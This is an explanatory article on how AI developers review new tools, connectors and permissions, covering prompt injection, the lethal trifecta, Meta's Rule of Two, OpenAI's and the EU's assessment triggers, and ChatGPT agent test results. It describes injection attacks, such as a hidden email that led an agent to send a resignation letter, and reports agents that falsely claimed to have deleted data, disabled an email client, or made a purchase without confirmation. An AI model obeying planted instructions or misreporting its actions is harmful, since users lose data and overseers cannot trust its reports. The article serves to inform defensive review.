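# How AI developers review new tools, integrations and permissions before launch

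## What a new tool or permission changes, and what a review must decide

An AI product consists of a model, the trained program that turns text or images into a response, and the software that a company builds around it. A developer can change the product a good deal without changing the model, for example by connecting the product to a web browser or letting it act in a user's email account. These changes can make the product more dangerous, and developers put many of them through a safety review before launch.

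The same model poses different risks in a chat window than in an assistant that can read a user's inbox and send email from her address. If she asks the chat model for a reply to her landlord and the reply is rude or reveals too much, it reaches the landlord only if she copies it into an email and sends it. The assistant could send the same reply before she has seen it. With the assistant, strangers can also put text in front of the model by emailing her, and the model can both read her bank correspondence and send it to others. The chat window still has risks, such as bad advice, but the model there can't forward her email.

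Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes the same point more generally in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). It divides an AI agent, meaning a model that chooses its own steps and tools to pursue a goal, into four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment it runs in. Most policy discussion concerns the model, but an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model open to attack.

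A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a browser, a terminal or an image editor. An integration, or connector, lets an AI product read from or act in another service, such as email or cloud storage. The permission scope is the data the product may read, the actions it may take, and which of those actions need the user's approval. A capability expansion is a change to any of these that widens what the product can do or whom it can affect.

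Many of these expansions are risky because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content an AI will read, aiming to make it act against its user's wishes. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term, explains the weakness in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A model receives the user's request and the web page or email she wants summarised as a single sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user herself tricks the model into saying something it shouldn't. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else.

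### Four questions about a change

Whoever reviews a capability expansion has four things to find out: what the system can now read, what it can now do, who is newly exposed, and whether anyone can undo the result. (Whether a change gets a review at all depends on the developer's written rules, where it has any.)

Permission to read can be risky too. An inbox contains the user's secrets alongside text from anyone who knows her address. The system may also retain what it reads after the task ends. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that learns of a confidential decision while helping one department and then mentions it while helping another.

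A tool's name is a poor guide to what it lets the system do. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, can send stolen data to an attacker. This includes tools meant only for reading the web. Permissions can limit what the system does with a tool. According to Anthropic, users of Claude's apps can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it, so they can let the assistant read a calendar freely but make it ask before sending an invitation.

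A new tool can also affect people who don't use it. On Christmas Day 2025, AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, set its AI agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received an unsolicited thank-you email, which Willison traced back to the project. According to AI Village's own summary, which appears in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, famous programmers were sent hundreds of unsolicited emails, and two more of them complained. No attacker was involved. The operators had chosen the goal and the tools, and a confirmation screen or privacy setting on their side would have given the recipients no say. Other organisations are in the same position when an assistant fills in their web forms or writes to their staff.

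Whether a mistake can be undone matters as much as how often mistakes happen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on an early agent that operated a web browser by cursor and keyboard, sorts actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily it could be reversed. OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks. Thirteen ended in errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have fixed within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication and a wrong food order. These rates come from a January 2025 model and are a poor guide to current ones, but the kinds of error are still worth testing for.

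In a later and much larger count, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude made the classifications, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are usually available. The average is therefore a poor guide to email tools, because a sent message can't be taken back.

 

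### Why tools need a joint review

Suppose a team separately approves an email reader, a web browser and a message sender. An assistant with only the email reader can't send private mail to anyone. With only the browser, it has no secrets to leak, and with only the message sender, it reads nothing but what its user types, so an outsider can't plant instructions. If one assistant has all three tools, a sentence planted on a web page can make it collect the private mail and send it to an attacker. In June 2025 Willison named this combination of private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel the "lethal trifecta". He listed 17 products and features in which it had appeared, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel, because they could not make the model reliably ignore the planted text.

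Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state (alters something outside itself, such as a file or a booking) or communicates externally.

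An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta allows an agent to move between configurations. For example, it might start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

A rule of this sort is attractive because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 tools make 6 pairs, 10 tools make 45, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. Checking pairs isn't enough, because the trifecta may need three tools to complete it, and 10 tools make 120 sets of three. Hardly any team will test all of those one by one, but a team can label each tool with the properties it brings and check which properties the whole set has, which takes ten labels instead of 120 tests. Each label has to list every property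 the tool brings, because a single tool can bring several. GitHub's official connector for AI agents had all three: it could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code, and publish the result.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft, while his own trifecta covers only data theft. But he then added that having only two of the three properties is not always safe, because untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even when no private data is involved. That seems right, since an agent with no secrets can still post abuse or delete a shared file on a stranger's instructions. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most serious results of prompt injection, and says that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

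### An email assistant gains permission to send

An assistant with read-only access to a user's email already has two of Meta's properties, because the inbox contains both private data and text from strangers. If the assistant has no way to send data out, an instruction planted in an email can corrupt a summary but do little else. Reviewers should check that assumption first, because a product that loads images from the web already has an outgoing channel. Giving the assistant permission to send email also creates one.

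| New harm | Test | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail reaches an attacker | Plant instructions in incoming mail, then ask for a routine task | Only known recipients, or approval of each draft | Attacks nobody tried; approval without reading |
| Phishing goes to the user's contacts from her real address | Plant instructions to write to everyone she is meeting | A cap on recipients | One convincing message to one person |
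| A false message commits her to something | Plant instructions to write to her employer | Approval that shows the recipient and the full text | A false message she approves in haste |
| A genuine message goes to the wrong person | Run everyday tasks with no attacker and count errors | The same approval, plus a delay before sending | Errors she overlooks too |
| Strangers get mail they never wanted | Set open-ended goals and count messages to new addresses | Limits on volume | The first unwanted message |

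OpenAI built an automated attacker to test the agent in its Atlas browser. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes one attack, in which the attacker planted an email whose hidden text told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent came across the email and, as eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports, sent the resignation instead. The user had done nothing careless, so reviewers have to start their test from a routine request.

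Test results also depend on how testers count successes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted instructions that told an agent to send phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, or to email out the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average attack success rate (the share of test attacks that made the system do what the attacker wanted) of 57% across five such tasks. That average combined a low rate for the file theft, the most harmful of the five, with a high rate for running a malicious script. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. An attacker who can send one email can send 25, so the higher figure is more realistic for an inbox. The model dates from 2024 and the percentages are out of date, but the reasons for scoring each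 harm separately and making repeated attempts still apply.

Testers should also check the mailbox rather than rely on the assistant's account of what it did. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of AI agents with access to email, found that some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its email client.

Meta works through a nearly identical case and offers three ways to stop the attack. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Most people want help with mail from people they don't know well, and an email assistant is of little use without access to the user's email. That leaves control over sending, which depends heavily on the confirmation step, where the user must approve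 the message.

How far a review can rely on a confirmation step depends on what enforces it. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before consequential actions. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked 92% of the time on average when it should have, so about one consequential action in twelve went ahead without a question. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. On email sites it added a "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user stopped watching. In February 2025 the NZ Herald carried an account of Operator buying a carton of eggs, with US$18.24 in added fees and tip, without the confirmation that OpenAI's rules required. Software that refuses to send until the user clicks would prevent such omissions, because it doesn't rely on the model to ask. The user could still click without reading the draft, and Anthropic observes that people sometimes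 tune out repeated prompts.

Some risk remains whatever the developer does. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a competition in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Reviewers of the send permission therefore have to decide, without proof of safety, how much harm attacks could still cause, who would be harmed, and whether the feature is worth that risk.

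### The usual order of a review

A typical review begins with a description of the change and a threat model, which is an account of who might use the change to cause harm and how. The team then tests the product, adds safeguards and decides whether to launch. If the team launches the feature, it does so in stages, monitors use and withdraws the feature if necessary. In practice, the team repeats steps because each new safeguard needs its own test.

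OpenAI's launch of its Operator agent is a fairly well documented example. OpenAI first sorted tasks and actions by risk and wrote rules for them. Its staff then red-teamed a version with no safeguards, deliberately attacking it to expose weaknesses. OpenAI added a first set of protections, gave the agent to outside testers in twenty countries, and added more protections based on their findings. The testers often used mock websites and test emails to avoid harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might have missed the worst real-world cases. This was one reason it gave for releasing Operator to a limited group first and monitoring how people used it.

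OpenAI also had to decide which earlier results still held. Operator was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already assessed for four kinds of severe risk. It kept the old ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity, and ran new tests only where it thought control of a computer could plausibly make a difference. These tests covered help with biological threats and the agent's ability to acquire resources and copy itself, and OpenAI rated both risks low. Reusing earlier ratings saves a lot of work and is probably unavoidable if companies are to review every substantial change. But it relies on a guess about what the new tool affects, and a wrong guess leaves a risk untested.

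Withdrawal, the last step, can be partial. A company can keep the assistant but remove its permission to send, much as the vendors on Willison's list kept their products but closed the outgoing channel. This is easier if the developer built the permission as a separate switch.

Most developers do not publish their internal launch procedures. Outsiders reconstruct them from system cards (reports on a model's or product's safety testing), help pages, announcements and accounts of failures. Anthropic acknowledges that companies use their own methods to test their agents' resistance to prompt injection and that nobody independently verifies the results. Two companies' figures are therefore seldom comparable. When a system card omits a test, an outsider usually can't tell whether the developer skipped it or ran it and kept the result private.

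## Written rules on when a change needs a new assessment

Developers keep most of their launch procedures private, but they publish some review triggers, which are the conditions under which a change needs a new safety assessment. OpenAI has published one that mentions new features, and the European Union's voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models includes one that mentions new tools. Both are meant mainly to prevent catastrophes, so a new connector or permission can expose users to serious harm without meeting either condition.

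### How OpenAI's framework treats new features

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is the company's policy for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A system at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before launching it. A system at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards even during development.

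Section 3.2 of the Framework sets out which launches need an assessment. It covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model (one of its most advanced) that it plans to release;
- an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it;
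- a significant change in the conditions under which OpenAI offers an existing model, such as "significant new features", that leaves the Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable";
- a minor update, or a smaller model derived from a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

A new tool or integration would usually have to qualify as a significant new feature to need a new assessment. Whether it qualifies depends on what the two reports contain.

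A Capabilities Report collects the results of automated tests that estimate whether a system has reached a threshold. OpenAI tries to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools). Its biology tests, for example, check whether the system can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. If the testers have already given the model a web browser, adding an ordinary browser to the product probably won't make the report out of date, but adding a tool they never tried might. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolding and testing techniques keep improving.

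The thresholds also refer to tools. A model can count as Critical in biology if someone could connect it to tools and equipment and have it produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In cybersecurity, one definition of Critical refers to a "tool-augmented model". So a new tool can in principle take a system over a threshold even if nobody has retrained the model.

The Safeguards Report seems easier to invalidate. It lists the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each to safeguards, and gives evidence of how well those safeguards work. It also estimates the remaining risk and notes the limits of the evidence. For example, OpenAI says such a report might rest on the claim that the model can't take a harmful action because it lacks the necessary output channel or permission. If OpenAI then grants that permission, the claim becomes false.

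Other claims can fail less visibly. A report might rely on monitors that catch dangerous requests, but a monitor built to read chat messages could miss harm the model does through tool calls. Or it might rely on the early users being trustworthy, which is weak evidence of what will happen when the feature opens to everyone. To decide whether a new feature falls within section 3.2, reviewers could start by checking which of the old report's claims it affects.

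### Who makes the decision

If a launch falls under the Framework, both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI. After reading the Capabilities Report, the SAG can conclude that the system has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study by an outside group.

If a system has crossed a threshold, the SAG then considers its safeguards. If it is confident that they reduce the risk of severe harm enough, it can recommend the launch. It can also ask for further tests of how well they work. If it finds them inadequate, it can recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of launch, which for a new tool might mean fewer users or narrower permissions. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

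The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The SAG has the final say on whether the Framework covers a doubtful case. This seems sensible, because a product team with a launch date has a reason to decide that its feature isn't significant. But someone first has to notice that the case is doubtful and bring it to the SAG, and the Framework has no rule about which features a product team must refer.

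### Whether OpenAI has replaced version 2

In August 2026 it looked as if OpenAI might soon replace these rules. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI had early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Framework. OpenAI used milder wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, where it promised to "evolve" the Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment and take better account of the environments in which models operate.

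Version 2 still appeared to be in force in November 2026. When OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, its *Path to Astra* cited the existing Framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on another framework, for the structured safety documentation that OpenAI thinks should be required before a company continues a frontier training run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes OpenAI's protections: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI did not present either of the two later documents as a third version of the Framework.

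In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. By then, OpenAI had paused some training and tightened its security and monitoring. Because it changed its practice before its written rule, anyone relying on the rule in September would have had an outdated picture of what OpenAI required.

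According to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), OpenAI also disbanded the Preparedness team behind the Framework in late July and divided the team's work on biological and cyber risks among other groups. The formal process can continue without the team, because the SAG makes the recommendations and the chief executive decides. It is less clear what happened to the informal work of spotting features that might need a review. This work may be easier if safety staff now sit closer to the products, or no one may be responsible for it.

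### The EU's rule on additional tools

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. Providers can meet those duties by following a Code of Practice, but they can also show compliance by other means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

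The Code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to few companies; the experts who led the drafting assumed 5 to 15 providers. A start-up that builds an email assistant on another company's model would therefore probably have no duties under them, even if its assistant had far broader permissions than any of the model maker's own products.

Measure 1.2 sets out two levels of assessment. The lighter level consists of quick tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that the company chooses in advance and has to justify. A company can define these points by time, by the amount of computing power used in training, by who has access to the model, or by the model's affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). The results may show that a full assessment is needed. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks,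 analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The company must complete a full assessment before it first puts a model on the market, and again in the circumstances described in Measure 7.6. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

In the Model Report, the company explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through "access to additional tools", and a material change in how the model is used or integrated into AI systems. Serious incidents and near misses can also be grounds for an update.

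The company must also state in its original report the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, that is also grounds for an update. This requirement could be more useful than the general list of examples, because the company must write the conditions before it has a particular feature to defend. For example, a company might report that the risks are acceptable only while the model cannot contact outsiders. A team that later wanted to add email would find it hard to call the change routine.

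The company normally has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report after it learns of the problem. But if a deliberate change to a model prompted the update, the company must finish the full assessment and the updated report before putting that change on the market. The AI Office then normally gets access to the new report within five business days.

It isn't entirely clear whether adding a tool counts as changing the model. The Code's glossary suggests that it does, since it treats versions of a model with access to different tools as different versions of the same model. But Measure 7.6 lists changes in integrations separately from changes in the model's affordances, and the chapter's introduction limits its scope to models, as opposed to AI systems, though assessments should still account for the software that might foreseeably surround a model. A company could therefore argue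 that a new connector changes only the system, so the looser deadline applies. That argument seems weak for a tool the model itself can call, and stronger for a change in where the product appears, such as a new button in an email app.

### What OpenAI's second framework leaves out

OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code and as the framework that California requires. When announcing it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

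OpenAI's trigger for an update resembles Measure 7.6 but differs in ways that matter for new tools. OpenAI will update its Model Report, after a systemic risk assessment, if something materially undermines the basis for considering the risks acceptable. One example is that the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Under the Code, a material change in the integrations can be a ground for reassessment. In OpenAI's version the change has to increase risk, so someone must form a view of the risk before the company knows whether it needs an assessment. OpenAI doesn't describe how that preliminary view is formed, so it could be quick and careless or quite thorough.

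OpenAI's document also has no equivalent of the phrase "access to additional tools", and it does not repeat the rule that the company must assess a deliberate change before it reaches the market. The update provision covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act.

The rules on six-monthly updates also differ. The Code excuses a company from updating the report on one of its most capable models if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. OpenAI's exemption mentions only capabilities. If OpenAI gave a model permission to send email and changed nothing else, the model's affordances would change, but its capabilities arguably wouldn't, because it would be no better at writing than before. OpenAI could then skip the update under its own wording, but would need some other exemption under the Code's.

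Because of these omissions, someone who reads only OpenAI's summary would not learn that an assessment may have to come before the launch. The omissions don't prove that OpenAI ignores the stricter rules, since the document is a summary and a company that follows the Code has to meet the Code's deadlines whether or not its summary mentions them.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has a narrower trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. OpenAI uses its Model Reports to meet this requirement. Retraining a model could plausibly count as a substantial modification. A developer that connects an unchanged model to a calendar would have a good argument that it has modified only the product. The EU glossary's broad view of model versions doesn't apply in California.

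### What the rules mean for an email assistant

When an email assistant gains permission to send messages, the likely harms, such as leaked mail or phishing, are serious for the people involved but fall far short of what the Preparedness Framework calls severe harm.

If 100 million people use the assistant, the new permission would have to cost each of them $2,000 on average to cause $200 billion in damage. Reaching the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's newer document would take only $10 each, though the losses would have to come from a single incident. A planted email could conceivably cause such an incident by making each assistant forward it to all of the user's contacts. This may not be likely, but a reviewer using the lower threshold would have a reason to consider it. Neither threshold accounts for the harm to a woman whose assistant forwards her medical correspondence to a stranger.

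| Rule | Relevant wording | Would the send permission trigger it? | Must the assessment come before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "significant new features" | Probably not, unless an existing safeguard depends on the model being unable to send | Yes, if the Framework covers the change |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | "access to additional tools" | Only if it materially undermines the case that systemic risks are acceptable | Yes, if it counts as a deliberate change to the model |
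| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | integrations that "materially increase risk" | Only if OpenAI expects a material increase in systemic risk | Not stated |
| California's SB 53 | "substantially modified" | Probably not, since the model is the same | The report is due by the time of deployment |

The answers depend on the model as well as the permission. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without step-by-step human guidance, if it has suitable tools and access. The safeguards for such a model may well limit what it can contact, and an email account would let it contact almost anyone. Email access could then make a Safeguards Report inapplicable, even though granting it to a weak model would be a routine product decision.

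For most products the permission would fall below all these thresholds, and users would depend on the developer's ordinary product review. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work addresses many harms less severe than those in the Preparedness Framework. Its work on the Operator agent supports this, since much of the testing there concerned mistakes and prompt injections that could never have killed thousands of people. But neither of its two frameworks commits the company to repeat such work when it adds a permission to a released product, or describes what would trigger a repeat. (Very large online platforms have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess some new functions.)

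When OpenAI announced version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it said it had already published findings for Operator and the research agent deep research, as well as for models such as GPT-4o. It committed to publishing findings with each future frontier model release. In the Framework, OpenAI promises public results for "major deployments", with redactions where necessary. The Framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish a decision that a new connector needs no assessment, or the reasons for that decision.

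### Judgment or fixed triggers

Critics of the Preparedness Framework think it leaves OpenAI too much discretion. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". He objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

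His objection applies at least as well to the review triggers. Of the four examples in section 3.2, only the one about frontier models has a reasonably firm boundary. The other three depend on whether a change or an increase is "significant" or "substantial", and OpenAI defines neither word. A company acting in good faith could use such wording to catch unforeseen risks. Under commercial pressure, it could decide that hardly any new feature is significant, and it would be hard to show that it had broken its own rule.

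In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes how the Framework's second version handles "unknown unknowns", which the first version treated as a separate category of threat. OpenAI now plans to revise the Framework when new threats become known, which Mowshowitz thinks defeats the purpose of the category. This matters for tools because new combinations of them can do harm in ways that fit none of the three tracked areas. Mowshowitz also disagrees with OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the Framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to some of them, but thinks OpenAI still has a responsibility of its own.

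The disagreement matters in practice for an assistant that can write to thousands of people, because under version 2 its ability to persuade them is no reason for an assessment. OpenAI's newer framework does cover "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, but the company believes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing the model beforehand. That could be right about the model, but it is a less convincing reason not to test the send permission, since a reviewer can check in advance whether the product limits how many strangers the assistant will write to.

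Developers have a reasonable case for relying on judgment. A fixed list of tools would soon be out of date, and a tool's name often doesn't show what it can do. OpenAI also releases products more often than it used to, and it expects most launches to need few new safeguards because they can reuse existing ones. If every connector triggered a full assessment, safety staff would spend much of their time on trivial changes. Industry lobbyists opposing six-monthly reports under the Code similarly argued that fixed schedules take engineers away from safety work to produce redundant documents. The Code's drafters accepted part of this reasoning when they made scrutiny proportionate to risk and let companies reuse assessments that still hold.

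Discretion can also make a developer more cautious about a launch. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence, as it did when it rated ChatGPT agent High for biological risk. A rigid rule requiring proof would have led to a less cautious rating.

However, the case for judgment is mostly an argument against requiring a full assessment every time, and it is a weak argument against a fixed trigger for a short check. A developer could require its safety staff to look at any change that lets a product read a new kind of private data, take in text from strangers, or send something out. An engineer can usually tell whether a feature does one of these things without estimating how dangerous it is. The safety staff would then use their judgment to decide how much testing the change needs. Measure 1.2 of the Code allows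 this, since a company can define its lighter-touch trigger points by affordances. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" conduct light-touch tests, and the trigger points it lists are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed.

OpenAI has adopted a firmer rule for its internal work. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at or above the level of its Sol model uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every use of the model with tools. Staff don't have to decide whether a particular tool is significant. The rule requires monitoring rather than a review, and the monitoring adds an estimated 20% or so to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Still, it shows that a developer can write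 a trigger based on tool use and apply it across a large organisation. A short check before a new permission reaches the public would probably cost far less than monitoring.

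## ChatGPT agent: several tools combined in one product

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined tools it had previously offered separately. OpenAI assessed the agent under its Preparedness Framework and published results comparing it with Operator, the browser agent released six months earlier. The new agent was better than Operator at ignoring stray instructions on web pages, but in tests attackers could extract private data from it more often than from Operator's most recent version.

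### What OpenAI combined

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists four components. The agent's research ability came from deep research, an assistant that searches many web pages and writes a long report. Its visual browser, which shows it each page as an image, came from Operator. OpenAI added a terminal, where the agent could run code to analyse data or produce slides and spreadsheets, and connectors that let it read sources such as the user's Google Drive.

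OpenAI also trained a new model for the product, in the same family as its o3 model. Any difference between ChatGPT agent and Operator could therefore come from the training, the tools, or both, and the published tests can't separate their effects.

OpenAI warned that prompt injection could do more harm than in its earlier launches because the agent had access to more tools at once. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check her calendar and recent emails. While looking at restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from her Gmail and send it to another website. With the code, the attacker might take over an account that she had never connected to ChatGPT. The agent in this example has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data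 out, which are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

### Results against Operator

OpenAI compared the agent with the original Operator, built on GPT-4o, and a later version built on o3. The figures are the percentage of cases each system handled correctly.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
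| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Resisting theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| Asking for confirmation when it should | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |

On the first test, the agent failed in 5% of cases, compared with 11% for the o3 version of Operator. But it did worse than that version on what OpenAI calls active data exfiltration, in which an attack on a web page tells the model to find sensitive information and then send it out. The agent failed in 33% of these cases, compared with 25% for the o3 version of Operator. All three systems did worse on this test than when the data was already in front of them.

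The drop in financial refusals is larger in relative terms. The agent wrongly went along with 11% of the financial tasks, compared with 2% for the later Operator. These tasks included transfers between accounts, which OpenAI's policy for the agent ruled out. OpenAI doesn't explain the decline. Training a model to complete longer tasks may make it less inclined to refuse them, but that is a guess. A confirmation step wouldn't help much, because a user who has just asked for a transfer will usually approve it.

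These percentages measure the model alone. The product also had monitors, filters and access restrictions, so the 67% doesn't mean that a third of such attacks would have succeeded against real users. A figure for the whole system would be more useful to users, but OpenAI didn't publish one. The visual-browser cases came from attacks that red teamers had found, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary web page would cause trouble. On a separate set of computer-generated web pages, read through the text browser, the agent ignored the planted instructions 99.5% of the time. Those pages may have been easier, so the higher score isn't good evidence that the text browser was safer.

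OpenAI gives no sample sizes for the comparisons either. If each system had faced 100 cases, the eight-point gap in active exfiltration would be about 1.25 times its standard error (a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance) and could easily be due to chance. The nine-point gap in financial refusals would be about 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 cases each, both gaps would probably be real.

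### Confirmations and very small tests

The overall confirmation rate hardly changed from Operator's. OpenAI considers 91% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. In separate results for critical actions, the agent asked before every financial transaction and every change to document permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. A score of 99.9% requires at least several hundred trials, so the omissions seem to be concentrated among less serious actions. There is no Operator figure for critical actions, so the two products can't be compared on financial transactions such as the unapproved egg purchase that the NZ Herald reported.

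Two other tests were very small. OpenAI's staff tried eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, such as typing personal details into a form, and the agent passed all eight. It also passed all ten tests of whether it would refuse to use highly sensitive personal data to make important decisions about housing, jobs or credit. The people most at risk from such decisions are applicants, who may never have used ChatGPT.

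An agent that leaked data in 10% of such tasks would still pass all eight tests 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8). To see how bad the agent could be, one can look for the failure rate p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^8 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.31

The eight passes are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 31%, and the ten passes with a rate as high as about 26%. It would take 299 trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. Even that result would hold only if the trials were independent and resembled what users do.

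Small manual tests provide almost no evidence about rare faults, but they are still worth running because they can expose common ones. A person who reads eight complete runs may also notice problems that an automated score would miss, and a single leak in those eight runs would have been a good reason to delay the launch.

### What OpenAI restricted at launch

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI switched off memory, which keeps facts from a user's earlier conversations. With memory on, a hijacked agent could have sent an attacker things the user had said months before in unrelated chats. This restriction does not rely on the model to recognise an attack, because the agent cannot access the remembered data.

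The terminal restrictions limited how the agent could send data out. OpenAI allowed the terminal to make only GET requests, which ask a server for a file, and only for images, certain datasets (such as official government data) and associated information. Without such limits, a hijacked agent could have written a short program to upload the user's files. OpenAI also added monitors and filters. But even a request for an image can leak data, and OpenAI doesn't say which sites the terminal could fetch images from, so an outsider can't tell how completely the restrictions stopped the terminal from sending data out.

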